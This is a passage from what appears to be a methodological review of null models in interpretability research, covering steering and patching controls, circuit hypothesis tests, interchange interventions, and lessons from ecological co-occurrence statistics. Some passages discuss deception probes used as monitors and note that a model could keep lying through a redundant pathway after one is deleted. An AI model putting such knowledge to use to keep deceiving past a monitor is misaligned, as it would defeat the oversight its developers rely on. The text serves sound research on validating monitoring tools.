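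Eftekharizadeh fixed this by replacing the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length. The part of the effect that depended on the donor's cue was then −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022, which includes effects several times larger than the 0.0028 from the fitted direction. The experiment shows that the original 0.194 was not evidence that cue information moved between runs, but it had little power to detect a small transfer. Researchers who report a patching effect should therefore separate the part that any donor produces from the part that depends on the donor's content.

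### The size of the edit

Two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. Erasing a direction $v$ from an activation $h$ removes a component of size $|h \cdot v|$, which is large only if the activation points along $v$. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of every edit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical scrambled-label edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real one, so a difference in size doesn't explain that failure. In Qwen3-8B, the control edits were 1.5 to 3.5 times as large as the real one, which could explain why the controls had larger effects.

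The measurement matters most for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added later under the same rules. The model passed on one of the two interventions, an interchange intervention, which replaces the component along the fitted direction with its value under the other cue instead of erasing it. The effect was only 0.00047, but across all three seeds the scrambled directions reproduced just 16 to 23% of it and the random directions 1 to 4%.

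However, the edits along the scrambled directions were only 36 to 39% as large as the edit along the real one, and those along the random directions were only 8 to 9% as large. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, scrambled edits of equal size would reproduce very roughly 40 to 65% of the real effect, and the result might have failed the 50% limit.

Matching the sizes guards against mistaking a bigger push for a more meaningful one, but it may also hide some of the effect. When the cue changes, the activation will change more along a direction that encodes the cue, so part of the difference in size is what the researcher is looking for.

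A second problem with the pass is that the swap changes the cue but not the answer, so it also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining. The direction may affect the explanation through this agreement rather than through the identity of the option. Eftekharizadeh let the pass stand and reported both alternative explanations next to it.

### Decodable but not used

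A property can be easy to decode and still have little influence on what the model does. The expert's cue was about as decodable in Llama-3.2-1B ($R^2$ of 0.94) as in the 3B model (0.95), but it changed the smaller model's answers less than half as often. In all four models, the tested edits moved the explanation by less than 1% of the cue's natural effect, even though $R^2$ was at least 0.94.

Jung and colleagues found a similar gap with stories. Relative to how common they were, upcoming social events were at least as decodable in Gemma-4-31B as in OLMo. But at the higher steering strengths, both adding and subtracting the probe's direction in Gemma lowered the share of social events, and most of the stories degenerated. Xu extracted analogy directions from models before instruction tuning, the training that teaches them to follow requests. Steering the Gemma-2 versions along these directions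 had almost no effect on the quality of explanations.

Despite these failures, the models may still use the information, since intervening along a probe's direction may be a poor way to change it. A probe is trained to predict a property, so its direction can include by-products that no later part of the network uses.

Whether a deception probe needs to find a direction the model uses depends on the probe's purpose. A monitor that only flags lies can rely on a by-product of lying, as long as the by-product keeps accompanying lies. But erasing the probe's direction can stop a model from lying only if the model uses that direction. To test whether it does, a developer could erase the direction and compare the change in lying with the change after erasing each of several hundred directions from probes trained on scrambled labels, keeping the edits similar in size. She should also report the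 cosines between those directions and the real one.

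## Null models for circuits and algorithms

A control for steering or patching compares one direction or donor with another. A circuit is a particular subset of a network's components that together are claimed to carry out a behaviour, so the obvious null cases are other subsets of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed the first systematic tests of this kind in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six published circuits.

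### Random circuits inside a trained network

Shi and colleagues treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feedforward layers, and each edge carries one node's output to another. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the output. To run a circuit alone, they keep its edges and replace the activations on all other edges with activations from a corrupted prompt. For example, given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1973 to "19–", GPT-2 small can fill in a later year. The corrupted prompt says 1901 instead of 1973, so almost any ending gives a later year. A circuit is faithful if its score on the task stays close to the full model's.

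Two of the six circuits are synthetic. A compiler called Tracr turned a known program into transformer weights, so the right answer is known in advance. Researchers found the other four in trained models:

- **Induction** repeats a pattern: after "A B … A", it predicts B.
- **Docstring** predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- **Greater-than** completes the sentence about the war.
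- **Indirect object identification (IOI)** completes "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna".

Three of the tests check strict properties. The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit outscores the full model about half the time, on 40% to 60% of examples. The null hypothesis of the independence test is that once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to measure how much an irrelevant edge matters. The null hypothesis for each edge of the original circuit is that removing it changes the score more than removing at least 90% of the irrelevant edges does.

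All three null hypotheses describe a good circuit, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject. This reverses the usual burden of proof. A small or noisy experiment makes it easier for a circuit to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the Type II error of the equivalence and independence tests.

The other two tests use random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each one by taking random walks through the graph from input to output until the collected paths contain enough edges. This null preserves the trained weights, the number of edges and the unbroken paths, but randomizes which edges the circuit contains. The sufficiency test compares the published circuit's faithfulness with the faithfulness of 100 random circuits. The partial necessity test removes the published circuit from the model and compares the damage with the damage from removing a random circuit.

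To pass either test, a circuit must beat at least 90% of random circuits, with 95% confidence. This means beating at least 96 of 100 random circuits, or about 9,050 of 10,000. With 10,000, a circuit that 8% of random circuits can match would pass easily, so a small p-value is strong evidence only that the circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits, not that random circuits rarely match it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Necessity, against edges outside the circuit | Necessity, against edges from the whole model |
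|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | pass | pass | pass | – | – |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The synthetic circuits pass all three strict tests, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The greater-than and IOI circuits, the only two from a full language model, fail all three. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the edges of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. A few edges of the docstring circuit could also be deleted, but it passed the minimality test because irrelevant edges in that small model have almost no effect, so even a circuit edge with a tiny effect has more than they do.

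In the sufficiency test, the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits that contain 30% of the model's edges, and the greater-than and IOI circuits beat random circuits that contain 90%. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds, because any large circuit whose edges matter should beat random circuits that are nearly as big as the model. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each one independently with probability 0.9, it will contain all 50 with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005.

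In the removal tests for greater-than and IOI, replacing every edge in the model with corrupted activations unexpectedly did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues set the removed activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these tests the closest existing version of the practice it recommends. It also cites later findings that circuits often fail to generalize and can change with minor experimental choices. Unlike Pandey's shuffle of attention heads within layers, the random walks do not control for depth.

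### Repeating the search on a randomized network

Comparing published circuits with random ones is unfair because researchers searched for only the published ones. A fair null would repeat the search, as it would when researchers choose the best layer for a probe.

One null model for a circuit search is the same search run on a randomized network. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated circuit discovery with an algorithm that removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. They included experiments on "reset networks", which no longer perform the task.

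A circuit search on a random network nearly always returns something, because some edges affect the output more than others in any network. The circuit may even be highly faithful, since it only has to reproduce the meaningless output of a network that can't do the task. The test statistic should therefore be the number of edges needed to reach a given faithfulness, or how well the circuit does the task. If the search selects edges for task performance, the circuit may do better than the random network it came from. The search has then trained a network by deleting edges, and the same process could account for part of a good score on the real network.

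### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, randomizes activations instead of edges or weights. The researcher first has to say exactly what each activation contributes. She then swaps the activations that, if her account is right, can be swapped without changing the model's behavior.

Each sentence in the IOI task mentions two people, A and B, and then one of them gives something to the other, so the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Suppose a researcher claims that an attention head sends later layers only information about which of these patterns the sentence has. If she is right, she can replace the head's activation with one from any other sentence with the same pattern, even if the names and objects are different. For components she considers irrelevant, she can use activations from any sentence.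 She makes all the replacements together and measures how well the model still does the task.

Unrestricted swapping provides a floor for accuracy. If a model's accuracy is normally 95%, falls to 50% when a researcher swaps everything freely, and is 86% when she makes only the swaps her explanation allows, then her explanation preserves (86 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 80%, of the model's advantage over the floor. The other 20% comes from information that her explanation left out.

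As in Shi and colleagues' strict tests, the null hypothesis is the researcher's own explanation, which gives her an incentive to be vague. If she claims that every activation encodes the whole sentence, she can swap it only with activations from identical sentences. These swaps change nothing, so her explanation scores 100%. A high score is good evidence only if the explanation permitted many swaps that could have changed the model's output.

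### Interchange interventions

A circuit shows where a computation happens. Researchers also want to know which algorithm the network uses, and they often test this with interchange interventions.

One algorithm for the IOI task has a single internal variable, which records whether the pattern of names is ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers with the second name if the pattern is ABAB and the first name if it is ABBA. Given "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", it answers "Anna". If we run it on the same sentence but set the variable to ABAB, it answers "Ben".

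The researcher makes the corresponding change in the network. She runs it on the sentence about Anna and Ben, called the base, and replaces the activations that are supposed to hold the variable with their values on the ABAB sentence, called the source. If the network also answers "Ben", it agrees with the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which they agree:

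$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{network}(b \leftarrow s) = \text{algorithm}(b \leftarrow s)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of base-source pairs $(b, s)$, the arrow stands for the swap, and the bracket is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. With two possible answers, guessing gives about 50%.

A network rarely stores a variable in a few neurons of its own, so the researcher has to find out where it is. In a method called distributed alignment search, she trains an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. She swaps some of these coordinates and converts the result back:

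$$h' = \phi^{-1}\left(\text{swap}\left(\phi(h_b), \phi(h_s)\right)\right)$$

The network stays fixed, and training adjusts $\phi$ to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's. In most published work $\phi$ is linear, which assumes that the network represents the variable along certain directions. The definition of IIA doesn't require $\phi$ to be linear.

### Algorithms in networks that cannot do the task

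In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under their assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. Passing the test with an unrestricted map therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

The proof works roughly as follows. Suppose every input produces different activations at a given layer. A flexible enough map can then identify the input in every coordinate, because a single real number can take more than enough values. After a swap, some coordinates identify the base input and others identify the source input, and together they determine the algorithm's answer. Ordinary inputs don't produce this mixture of coordinates, so we are free to have the map convert it back to an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then computes the algorithm's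 answer, which the network only reads out.

The proof assumes that the inputs are countable, that the network keeps them distinct at every layer, and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible answer. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random real-valued weights keep their inputs distinct with probability 1. However, the theorem establishes only that a perfect map exists, and that map may be impossible to learn from limited data.

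Sutter and colleagues found that they could often learn such a map, even for networks that can't do the task. They used reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps and tested them on pairs held out from training. On the IOI task, such a map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after full training, but the researchers could still align them with the algorithm.

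They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With an eight-layer map, IIA was close to perfect from the beginning, so it did not show when the model learned the task. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

In another experiment, a small network received four vectors, and its task was to determine whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. On untrained networks, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. But for one algorithm, which copies the first vector and leaves all the comparisons for later, a flexible map's IIA stayed near 50% even on trained networks. The map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million, so it was probably too small to do what the theorem requires.

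The untrained networks are the null cases, and IIA is the test statistic. With an eight-layer map, the trained model and the null cases all score close to 100%, so the comparison has no power. The trained model may well use the algorithm, but this test can't provide evidence of it.

### Restricting the map

An obvious defence is to use only linear maps, which can't compute as much of the algorithm themselves. Sutter and colleagues provide some good evidence for this. They trained small networks to use a known algorithm on a logic task with three conditions, P, Q and R. One algorithm for the task computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "P or R", then checks whether that and Q are both true. The two always give the same answer, so only their internal variables can distinguish them.

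With a linear map at the relevant layer, IIA was essentially perfect for whichever algorithm Sutter and colleagues had trained the network to use. The second algorithm scored about 0.75 when the network had been trained to use the first, and the first scored about 0.65 when it had been trained to use the second. The linear map was therefore enough to identify the right algorithm both times, although the wrong one still scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With a nonlinear map, the difference between the algorithms almost vanished in both cases.

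A linear map, however, would miss any variables that the network represents nonlinearly. In the task with four vectors, linear IIA fell sharply at the third layer of the trained network, while nonlinear IIA stayed near its maximum. Either the network represents the variables nonlinearly there, or the nonlinear map computes them itself, and IIA could be high in either case. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes, and Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes never settled how complex a probe should be. Linear maps are not completely safe either, because their IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

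A harder test set may help more than a simpler map. In the main IOI experiment, the training and test data had different sentences but shared names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on new names, even their nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still reached an IIA of 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names, much as a flexible probe can memorize the part of speech of individual words.

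This result restores much of the test's value, though it comes from one layer of one model. Researchers claiming that a network implements an algorithm should therefore fit the same kind of map to many random networks, test every map on names or objects it was not fitted to, and report the gap between the trained and random networks at several levels of map flexibility. That gap measures how much easier training made the algorithm to find, which is a weaker claim than that the network uses it.

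### When a random network can do the task

So far, we have assumed that the random networks lack the algorithm, but this assumption can fail. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the blocks of a transformer at their random starting weights and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. The resulting networks could do modular arithmetic, add decimal numbers, recall associations and check whether parentheses balance.

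A network that does modular addition with untrained blocks is not a null model for the claim that a trained network implements modular addition. If a circuit search finds an addition mechanism in both networks, it may have been right both times. A researcher who concluded that her method finds mechanisms everywhere would be making a Type II error caused by the Narcissus effect, in which the null model contains the effect being tested. The same network is a good null model for the narrower claim that modular addition requires training the blocks, and Zhong and Andreas's result counts against that claim.

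It matters whether the embeddings were trained to work with the random blocks. In Heap and colleagues' networks with trained embeddings, they were not, so there is little reason to expect those networks to add numbers. Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings to exploit whatever their random blocks computed. Fitting an alignment map to a random network is similar to Zhong and Andreas's method, since it also adds trained parameters around a fixed random computation.

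The simplest precaution is to run the null networks on the task. An apparent mechanism for the task is a false positive if the network fails, but a network that succeeds must have some mechanism, even if nobody trained its blocks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Since these networks do compute the gate, an explanation is not necessarily an artifact, but it is unclear why there were several.

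### Counting the explanations of a small network

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from incompatible ones. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria for circuits and algorithms make explanations identifiable, using networks small enough to list the candidates. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

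They first looked for circuits by running each subnetwork on its own and keeping the 85 that computed XOR without error. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron in a way that was consistent with the neuron's activations and with the gates feeding into it. Each circuit had 535.8 valid assignments on average, which gave about 45,500 explanations in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network where it fits. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

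As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates.

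These totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues list, one neuron counts as a NAND gate if the boundary between 0 and 1 is set at −0.003, and as a NOR gate if it is set at 0.321. NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only when both are 0. The neuron's activation is evidently highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. Both labels describe this correctly and differ only in where they divide the range. An explanation that allowed three levels would replace both.

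Other differences are harder to dismiss. Two circuits that share few neurons lead to different predictions about what will happen if we delete one of them. XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide few constraints, but Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network. They trained it to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in their experiments, and they doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

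### Two pathways

A network with two redundant pathways shows why beating a null model doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy it, and the output is

$$Y = A \text{ or } B$$

The three candidate circuits are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. We run each one by setting any component outside it to 0. All three give the right output for both inputs, so all are perfectly faithful.

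Now suppose A and B are among 100 components, and the other 98 have nothing to do with $X$ or $Y$. We compare each circuit with random circuits of the same size. A random component is as good as A only if it is A or B, which has probability 2/100, so {A} has p = 0.02. So does {B}. A random pair is as good as {A, B} if it contains at least one of the two, as 197 of the 4,950 possible pairs do, so p is about 0.04. All three circuits are significant at the 0.05 level, but {A, B}, the only complete one, has the largest p-value.

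Interventions on single components can tell them apart:

| Intervention | Real output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None, X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0, X = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0, X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only {A, B} predicts every result. But a researcher who used the same interventions just to look for necessary components might wrongly discard both A and B, because the output stays correct when either one is removed.

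With a third copy, C, switching off one component at a time would no longer be enough, because the circuit {A, B} would predict all those results correctly while leaving out C. The researcher would have to switch off A and B together, or set C to 1 when $X$ is 0. *Dead Salmons* calls this redundancy overdetermination and notes that it is common in large networks, where other pathways can compensate for a deleted component. It recommends more targeted interventions, and distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, in which many models fit the same data. Underspecification mainly affects methods such as probes, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed.

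Sampling more random circuits would only make the three p-values more precise. A null model can show that a circuit does better than chance, but choosing between circuits that all do better than chance requires an experiment for which they predict different results.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that on a pragmatic view, an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict or control a model. If $X$ is a model's decision to lie, the circuit {A} is enough for a monitor, but if a developer deletes A, the model will keep lying through B.

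## Measuring how often a null model errs

A researcher can measure how often a null model misleads by running it on cases where she already knows the right answer. Gotelli (2000) did this in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* for the kind of matrix at the centre of the island-bird dispute.

### Nine null models on random matrices

A null model can treat the species totals in three ways. It can fix each total at its observed value. It can let the totals vary but make each species' chance of filling a place proportional to how common it is. Or it can ignore the totals and treat all species alike. The same three choices exist for the island totals, so there are nine null models in all.

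Gotelli combined these with four test statistics. Two are the number of checkerboard pairs and the C-score. Another counts the different combinations of species that occur on islands, since competition should rule some combinations out. The last, the variance ratio, measures how much the number of species varies between islands. It depends only on the totals, so if a null model fixes both kinds of total, every null matrix has the same variance ratio and the statistic is useless.

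To measure Type I errors, Gotelli took a real matrix of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands and scattered its 55 occurrences at random. Gotelli did this in four ways, made 100 matrices each way, and tested each matrix against 1,000 null matrices. A result counted as significant if it fell in the top or bottom 5% of the null distribution, so a sound test should reject about 10% of the random matrices. The table gives the average share rejected under each null model.

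| | Islands alike | Islands proportional | Island totals fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Species alike** | 49% | 43% | 70% |
| **Species proportional** | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| **Species totals fixed** | 6% | 14% | 6% |

How a null model treats species affects its error rate far more than how it treats islands. A null model that fixes the island totals but treats all species as equally common rejected 70% of matrices that contained no competition, an example of the Jack Horner effect. The averages also hide some variation between statistics. The null model with fixed species totals and proportional islands rejected 27% of the random matrices when Gotelli used the C-score, but only 2% when he used the number of species combinations.

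### Adding noise to a checkerboard

Measuring Type II errors requires matrices with a real pattern. Diamond and Gilpin had published a 20 × 20 matrix in which 100 of the 190 pairs of species never share an island, as an example of what a good test should detect. Nearly all of Gotelli's tests detected the pattern at p < 0.001, so the matrix was too easy a case for comparing their power.

Gotelli therefore removed the matrix's pattern gradually. He swapped the contents of two random cells in each row, tested the matrix again, and repeated this until each row had undergone 20 swaps. A test has little power if it loses significance after the first few swaps, when most of the pattern remains. If the result is still significant after all 20, it is a false positive, because the swaps have destroyed the pattern by then.

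The best combination was the C-score with both totals fixed, which stayed significant until the swaps had rearranged about half the cells. The number of checkerboard pairs often lost significance almost at once, because two species stop being a checkerboard pair as soon as they share one island, and a single mistaken bird record could make them appear to share one.

Gotelli presents this as evidence against the charge that fixed totals hide competition, but it answers only part of the charge. The planted pattern is only in which islands each species occupies, and swapping cells within a row never changes how many it occupies. So the experiment can't show how much power the test loses when competition has also made some species rarer, which was Diamond and Gilpin's main worry.

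### Opposite verdicts on the same finches

The real finch matrix shows how much these choices matter. It has 91 checkerboard pairs and a C-score of 3.79. Gotelli tested whether each was higher than expected, as competition would predict. Two of the nine null models gave these results:

| Null model | Expected checkerboard pairs | p | Expected C-score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both totals | 71.2 | 0.001 | 7.21 | 1.000 |
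| Fixes both totals | 89.3 | 0.239 | 2.75 | <0.001 |

Changing the null model reverses the verdict on either statistic, and changing the statistic reverses the verdict of either null model.

When the null model ignores how many islands each species occupies, the finches seem to avoid each other according to the number of checkerboard pairs and to share islands unusually often according to the C-score. Both results can arise because some finches are much more widespread than others. Suppose two species have six occurrences between them on 19 islands. They share no island with probability 0.58 if each has three, and 0.74 if one has five and the other has one. Unequal totals therefore produce more checkerboard pairs by chance. But they also lower the C-score, because a pair that shares no island adds 3 × 3 = 9 to the sum behind the score in the equal case and only 5 × 1 = 5 in the unequal case.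 A null model that makes all species equally common produces too few checkerboard pairs and too high a C-score.

Fixing both totals rules out this explanation, but the two statistics still disagree. Gotelli concludes that the finches share fewer islands than chance predicts but show no tendency to exclude each other completely. The statistics do measure different things. Among the 10,000 rearrangements of the matrix that Gotelli searched, the one with the most checkerboard pairs had 98, compared with an average of about 90, but its C-score was slightly below average.

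For island data, Gotelli recommends starting with the C-score and keeping both totals fixed, then trying other combinations to see which assumptions affect the result. He admits that this may tempt ecologists to search for the analysis that supports what they already believe. A researcher can guard against this by naming her main test in advance and reporting all the others she ran.

### How random matrices decide the winner

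Gotelli's error rates depend on how one makes a matrix "without competition", and there are many ways to do that. Molina and Stone (2019), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, argue that this makes such benchmarks a poor guide to choosing a null model. They mainly criticize Ulrich and Gotelli's 2010 extension of the method, which compared 84 combinations of null model and statistic, but they apply the argument to the original too.

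A Type I error is the rejection of a null model that is true. If the test matrices come from the null model, a test at the 5% level rejects it for 5% of them by construction, whichever null model is used. A rejection rate of 70% can only mean that the matrices came from some other process and that the test detected the difference, so this rate measures the test's power.

The benchmark then favours whichever null model most resembles the process that made the test matrices. In Gotelli's design, one of the four kinds of random matrix was made by scattering all the occurrences freely, which is what the null model that ignores both totals does. That null model should reject only about 10% of those matrices, so to average 49% across all four kinds it must have rejected about 62% of the others. If Gotelli had made all the test matrices by free scattering, that null model would have looked excellent.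 The other three kinds kept the species totals fixed, as do the three null models that did best.

Molina and Stone argue that if we know the process that generates the test matrices describes a community without competition, we should use that process as the null model and discard the others. If we don't know this, they argue, we have no reason to evaluate the others against it. They add that choosing the test with the fewest rejections favors insensitive tests.

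I would not throw out Gotelli's numbers on these grounds.

A significant result from a community without competition will mislead an ecologist who wants to know about competition, whatever statisticians call the mistake. If a Type I error is any rejection when the claimed effect is absent, Gotelli measured Type I error rates for communities like the test matrices. Ecologists can take those rates as a warning that ignoring differences between species is dangerous, but can't use them to establish which null model is best for a particular archipelago.

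Molina and Stone advise ecologists to choose a null model based on what they know about the system, then test how robust it is to small, graded violations of its assumptions. For example, a researcher's null model may fix the species totals even though surveys miss some birds. She can add increasingly large random errors to the totals of artificial communities without competition and see how large the errors must be before her test rejects the null model too often. She can then compare that size with the errors in her own survey.

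### Networks with a planted mechanism

The same experiment is possible with neural networks, because researchers can build a network that implements a mechanism they chose. *Tracr* (2023) introduced the compiler used to build the two synthetic circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, and proposed using compiled networks to calibrate interpretability tools. It concedes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition.

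In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic test cases by training networks to contain a known circuit. They assigned each part of an algorithm to particular attention heads and feedforward layers. During training, they performed interchange interventions on the algorithm and the network together and penalized the network when its answer differed from the algorithm's. This alone lets other components contribute to the output, so they also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalized any change in the output. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the IOI task.

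A version of Gotelli's experiment could use such networks as follows:

1. **Plant the mechanism.** Train many networks that contain it, and confirm with interchange interventions that they use it.
2. **Degrade it.** Scramble a growing share of the circuit's weights, measuring at each step how well the planted variables still control the output.
3. **Run every null model at every step.** Record how often each one leads to a rejection, and where it stops detecting the mechanism.
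4. **Repeat on networks that lack the mechanism.** The share of rejections is the false-positive rate.

Scrambling a circuit also damages the network in general, so a test might lose significance because of that damage rather than the loss of the mechanism. A researcher can check for this by scrambling the same number of weights outside the circuit.

Choosing networks without the mechanism raises Molina and Stone's problem again. If she uses random networks and the null model is full reinitialization, the false-positive rate will automatically match the chosen threshold, and she will learn nothing from the experiment. She needs networks that do the task another way. Sutter and colleagues' logic task would suit this, since they trained networks to use either of two algorithms that always give the same answer. A test for one algorithm should not reject the null on networks trained to use the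 other.

A reasonable estimate doesn't need a huge number of networks. With 100, an estimated false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues usually trained each of their networks in one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

### Errors that researchers have measured

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of their networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. Conmy and colleagues' edge-removal algorithm, ACDC, outperformed Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two.

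How Gupta and colleagues trained the networks may have influenced this result. Gradients in these networks are very small, and they suspect this is because they trained the networks to respond perfectly to interchange interventions. Small gradients would handicap methods that depend on gradients and favour ACDC, which intervenes directly. But they can't handicap every gradient method, because one that averages gradients along a path between two inputs did about as well as ACDC.

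Gupta and colleagues scored the methods by AUC, which measures how well a method ranks edges but doesn't give an error rate at the threshold a researcher would choose. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, counted errors on InterpBench with the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges on which the recovered and planted circuits differ. Their method, CircuitLasso, was about as accurate as the best intervention-based methods and needed far less computation. But this distance counts false and missed edges together, so it can't show which kind of error is more likely.

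Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, came closer to Gotelli's noise experiment, but they degraded the proposed circuit instead of the network. They replaced one component, or between 5% and 75% of the components, of a known circuit with others from outside it, then compared circuits of equal size in pairs. A comparison was an error if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the full model's answers on new prompts.

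Geng and colleagues measured how often faithfulness made this error on ten InterpBench networks. When they filled the excluded connections with activations from other prompts, it occurred in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons between altered circuits. When they used zeros instead, it occurred in 8.4% to 70.2%. In one network, using zeros led to the wrong choice in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one, and the favoured circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the rejected one. Geng and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the replaced activations, which put the remaining components in unfamiliar conditions. When they restored selected original activations in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the wrong choices reversed.

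The comparison between zeros and activations from other prompts slightly favors activations from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues also used them to measure which circuit reproduced more answers. Even with that advantage, errors reached 16.3%. A null model that compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits would have the same errors, because they come from the test statistic.

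None of these experiments measures how often a null model errs. Yin and colleagues counted the errors of search methods, and Geng and colleagues counted the errors of a score. Nobody in this work has tested each of several null models with each of several statistics on planted mechanisms, as Gotelli did for birds. InterpBench also leaves out SAEs, because each of its networks does a single task and has too few features to test SAEs properly. The artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* have known features, but no network uses them. The error rates of the usual null models remain unknown for deception probes and steering directions in large models.

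### Error control for SAE features

Another approach uses a procedure that guarantees a limit on errors. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for SAE latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M. The method gives each latent a knockoff, an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other latents but no connection to the sentiment labels beyond what the real latents explain. A classifier receives both, and a latent counts as a discovery if the classifier relies on it much more than on its knockoff.

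Useless latents should lose to their knockoffs as often as they win, so the number of latents that lose by a large margin estimates the number of false discoveries among those that win by a large margin. Enkhbayar capped the expected share of false discoveries at 10% and selected 129 of the 512 most active latents. By the method's formula, at most 11 latents can have lost by as large a margin, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.09.

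The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs imitate the latents correctly. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE latents are often exactly zero, which a Gaussian variable almost never is. The real share of false discoveries could therefore be higher than 10%, and there is no known answer to check it against. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because the test may have missed some real ones.

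Khera's 2026 workshop paper, *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tests latents by removing them and measuring the effect on the output. The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The researcher starts with a stake of 1, which grows when removing the latent has the predicted effect and shrinks when it doesn't. If the latent has no effect, the expected stake never exceeds 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop at any time. With an ordinary p-value, stopping at the first significant result would inflate the Type I error rate.

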